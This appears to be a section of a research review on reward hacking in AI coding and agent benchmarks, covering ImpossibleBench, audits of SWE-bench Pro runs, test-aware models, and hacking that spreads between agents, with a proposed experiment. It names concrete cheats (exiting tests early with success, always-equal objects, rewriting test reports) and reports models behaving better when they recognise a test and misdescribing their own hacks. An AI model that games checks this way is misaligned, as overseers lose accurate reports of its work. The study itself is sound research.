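In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so any model that passed must have cheated. The main instructions prohibited changing the tests and told the model to stop and explain if it found a flaw, but there was no penalty for cheating. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of realistic tasks involving many files, but on only 2.9% of short single-file tasks. More capable models generally cheated more on the realistic tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

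The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the short tasks. Looser versions prohibited changing the tests, but a model could obey that rule and still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected result. The strictest version also prohibited writing code just to pass the tests. On short tasks with two contradictory tests, the strictest version reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the realistic tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

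Giving models the option to hand the task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues found that making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop models that used special cases or redefined what it meant for two values to be equal.

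Stating a rule's purpose can also stop a capable model from exploiting a loophole. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make a change that the policy prohibited. The model stopped doing this when the policy stated that its intent was to prevent any path to modification.

### Ability to do the task honestly

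Results can differ in tests where the learner can still succeed honestly. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests of the same requirements. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest had some gap. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that hacking mostly rose with task difficulty. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

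These results can be consistent with those of Zhong and colleagues. Suppose two models never cheat on tasks they can do and cheat on half of those they can't. If the weaker model can do 40% of the tasks, it cheats on 30% overall, and if the stronger one can do 80%, it cheats on 10%. On impossible tasks, both cheat half the time. The stronger model looks more honest when some tasks are doable only because it can do more of them.

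*Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic puzzle in which models could alter the checker, shows that a model's starting point matters too. Without earlier training on examples that contained cheating, only two of eight models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other models on examples that included a little cheating. Two larger Qwen models went on to cheat on most puzzles, while two smaller models stayed below 20% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly cheated at all. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 80% when a higher share of the examples contained cheating, which shows that it could learn the trick but needed to see it more often.

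*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and one from after. This isolates the effect of training better than comparing unrelated models would. None of the eight settings tested has a norm penalty. In one, a customer-service model could avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. The later model in each pair gamed its instructions 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere.

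Some of this increase came from ability alone, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to game it. More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

### Rates that rose and then fell

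The newest comparisons do not show a steady trend. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited existing coding runs, so they added no penalty or warning. The table shows their results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. A task counts if the model passed it and at least one passing attempt contained a confirmed violation. Most violations involved looking up the official solution in the project's history.

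| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the count. To check how much this mattered, Luo and colleagues looked at only the 36 tasks that both models passed. Fable 5 still had violations on 67% of them, so the change in tasks explains little of the fall in violations. The researchers could not rule out differences in access to the internet or to project histories, so they don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

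Access to existing fixes certainly matters. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix for 63% of the problems it solved on the same benchmark. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked the sources of these fixes.

Developers' own tests also mostly show improvement. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the new models wrote expected answers directly into code 67% to 69% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a later Anthropic report, summarised in *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and the older Opus 4.6 on 45%. With an instruction against hacking, the rates were 20% and 37.5%. On impossible computer-use tasks, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher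 with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Staying within a boundary is closer to obeying a norm than what most coding tests measure, but again the result does not show how a learner would respond to a penalty.

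### Models that recognise a test

A low cheating rate can also mean that a model has recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of tests designed to tempt models, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. When one of these tests included an added line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

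On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws. peralice calls these results tentative, but they suggest that some of the improvement may be limited to situations that look like tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's auditors found signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

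### Hacking that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up an exploit from each other. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained four small language models on hard programming problems. The reward depended on passing tests in a common testing program, while a stricter checker that did not affect the reward measured real solutions. The instructions described three ways to cheat: ending the test program early with a signal of success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a file that reports failures as passes.

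The researchers tested five versions of the rest of the instructions. Under all five, the models learned to pass by cheating, while real solutions stayed near zero. The two versions that condemned hacking delayed it and reduced it modestly, but they had a larger effect on what most of the models wrote. The table shows the percentage of confirmed hacks in which the model's written reasoning openly described the trick.

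| Instruction | Qwen 14B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
| Your only goal is to pass | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Neither permission nor prohibition | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Do not hack | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Only dangerously misaligned AIs hack | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

The models received no penalty for breaking the prohibition, since a successful hack earned as much reward as a real solution. In the terms of the lawn example, λ was zero. The experiment therefore shows how weak an instruction can be when the reward contradicts it, but not how well a penalty would have worked.

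Hu and colleagues also asked the smaller Qwen model about the tricks after it had trained under the last instruction. It still identified them as reward hacks, but when asked about its own use of them, it often described them as ways to prevent hacking.

To study how hacking spreads, the researchers trained models that had read documents about the testing software but whose instructions did not mention hacking. These models learned to cheat too. The researchers then took passing code that two of them had written for other problems and showed it as examples to 14 models that had not had this training. Given ten examples from the model that mainly altered test reports, Claude Opus 4.7 used a hack in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and both GPT-5.5 and the smallest Qwen model in only 0.4%.

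A low rate of hacking can reflect either inability or unwillingness. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so inability is unlikely to explain its rate. But when its first attempt failed and it received the error message, it then used a hack 25% of the time.

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for an exploit to spread through a chain of agents, each of which learns from the passing code of the one before. When hacks are still rare, their share of passing code grows at each step by a factor of

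*R* = *k* × *θ* / *u*

Here *k* is the number of examples each agent sees, *θ* is the chance that an agent hacks when exactly one example contains a hack, and *u* is its chance of passing when no example contains one. The exploit spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1.

Greater ability can raise both *θ* and *u*, so it can either raise or lower *R*. Suppose each agent sees five examples. A weak agent with *θ* = 0.02 and *u* = 0.2 has an *R* of 0.5. A more capable agent with *θ* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.4 has an *R* of 1.25, so the exploit spreads. A still more capable agent with the same *θ* that solves 80% of problems (*u* = 0.8) has an *R* of about 0.63. In the experiments, chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents amplified one exploit on hard problems, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive along the chain.

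Asking agents to review their own code reduced hacking in every model tested. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some real solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the original tests.

### An experiment to separate the predictions

The evidence supports neither prediction as a general law. Hacking rates rose and then fell as models became more capable, so ability alone cannot explain them. The loophole tests and the questions put to the Qwen model show that a model can identify what a person wants, or identify a trick as cheating, and still act otherwise. In NormGym the obstacle was identifying the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed a norm once someone stated it. Identifying a purpose and acting on it are separate abilities, and training can improve one without the other.

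Almost none of these studies used a norm penalty. A direct test could use the delivery robot's norm of protecting the garden, with a penalty of 8 for touching the lawn. Researchers would take language models of at least ten sizes from one family, all pretrained on the same data, and train them in thousands of simulated gardens. Each garden would have a compliant route and an unpenalised shortcut. Some shortcuts would damage plants, while others, such as a gravel drive, would be harmless, so the test would also detect needless caution.

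The simulator would record damage to every plant, but this record would never affect the reward or the choice of which model to keep. Before and after training, researchers would ask each model which routes the owner would object to. One group of models would train without a penalty, another with the penalty, and a third with the penalty and a sentence explaining its purpose. Some robots would trample flowers even without a penalty, so only trampling beyond the first group's level would count as gaming the penalty.

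If better search matters most, larger models should do more of this additional damage, even when they answer the questions correctly. If understanding the purpose prevents damage, damage should fall as the answers improve. Researchers should compare gardens where every model can reliably stay on the pavement, to rule out the simpler explanation that larger models are just better at doing so. If damage falls only in the third group, the models understand the purpose but need to be told to act on it.

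Training would have to continue long after the results seemed to settle, because a model that avoids the flower bed at first might eventually try it and earn the 9. The final tests should include gardens that do not look like tests. They should also cover many gardens, because if a robot tramples the flowers in one garden in a hundred, researchers need about 300 gardens for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.
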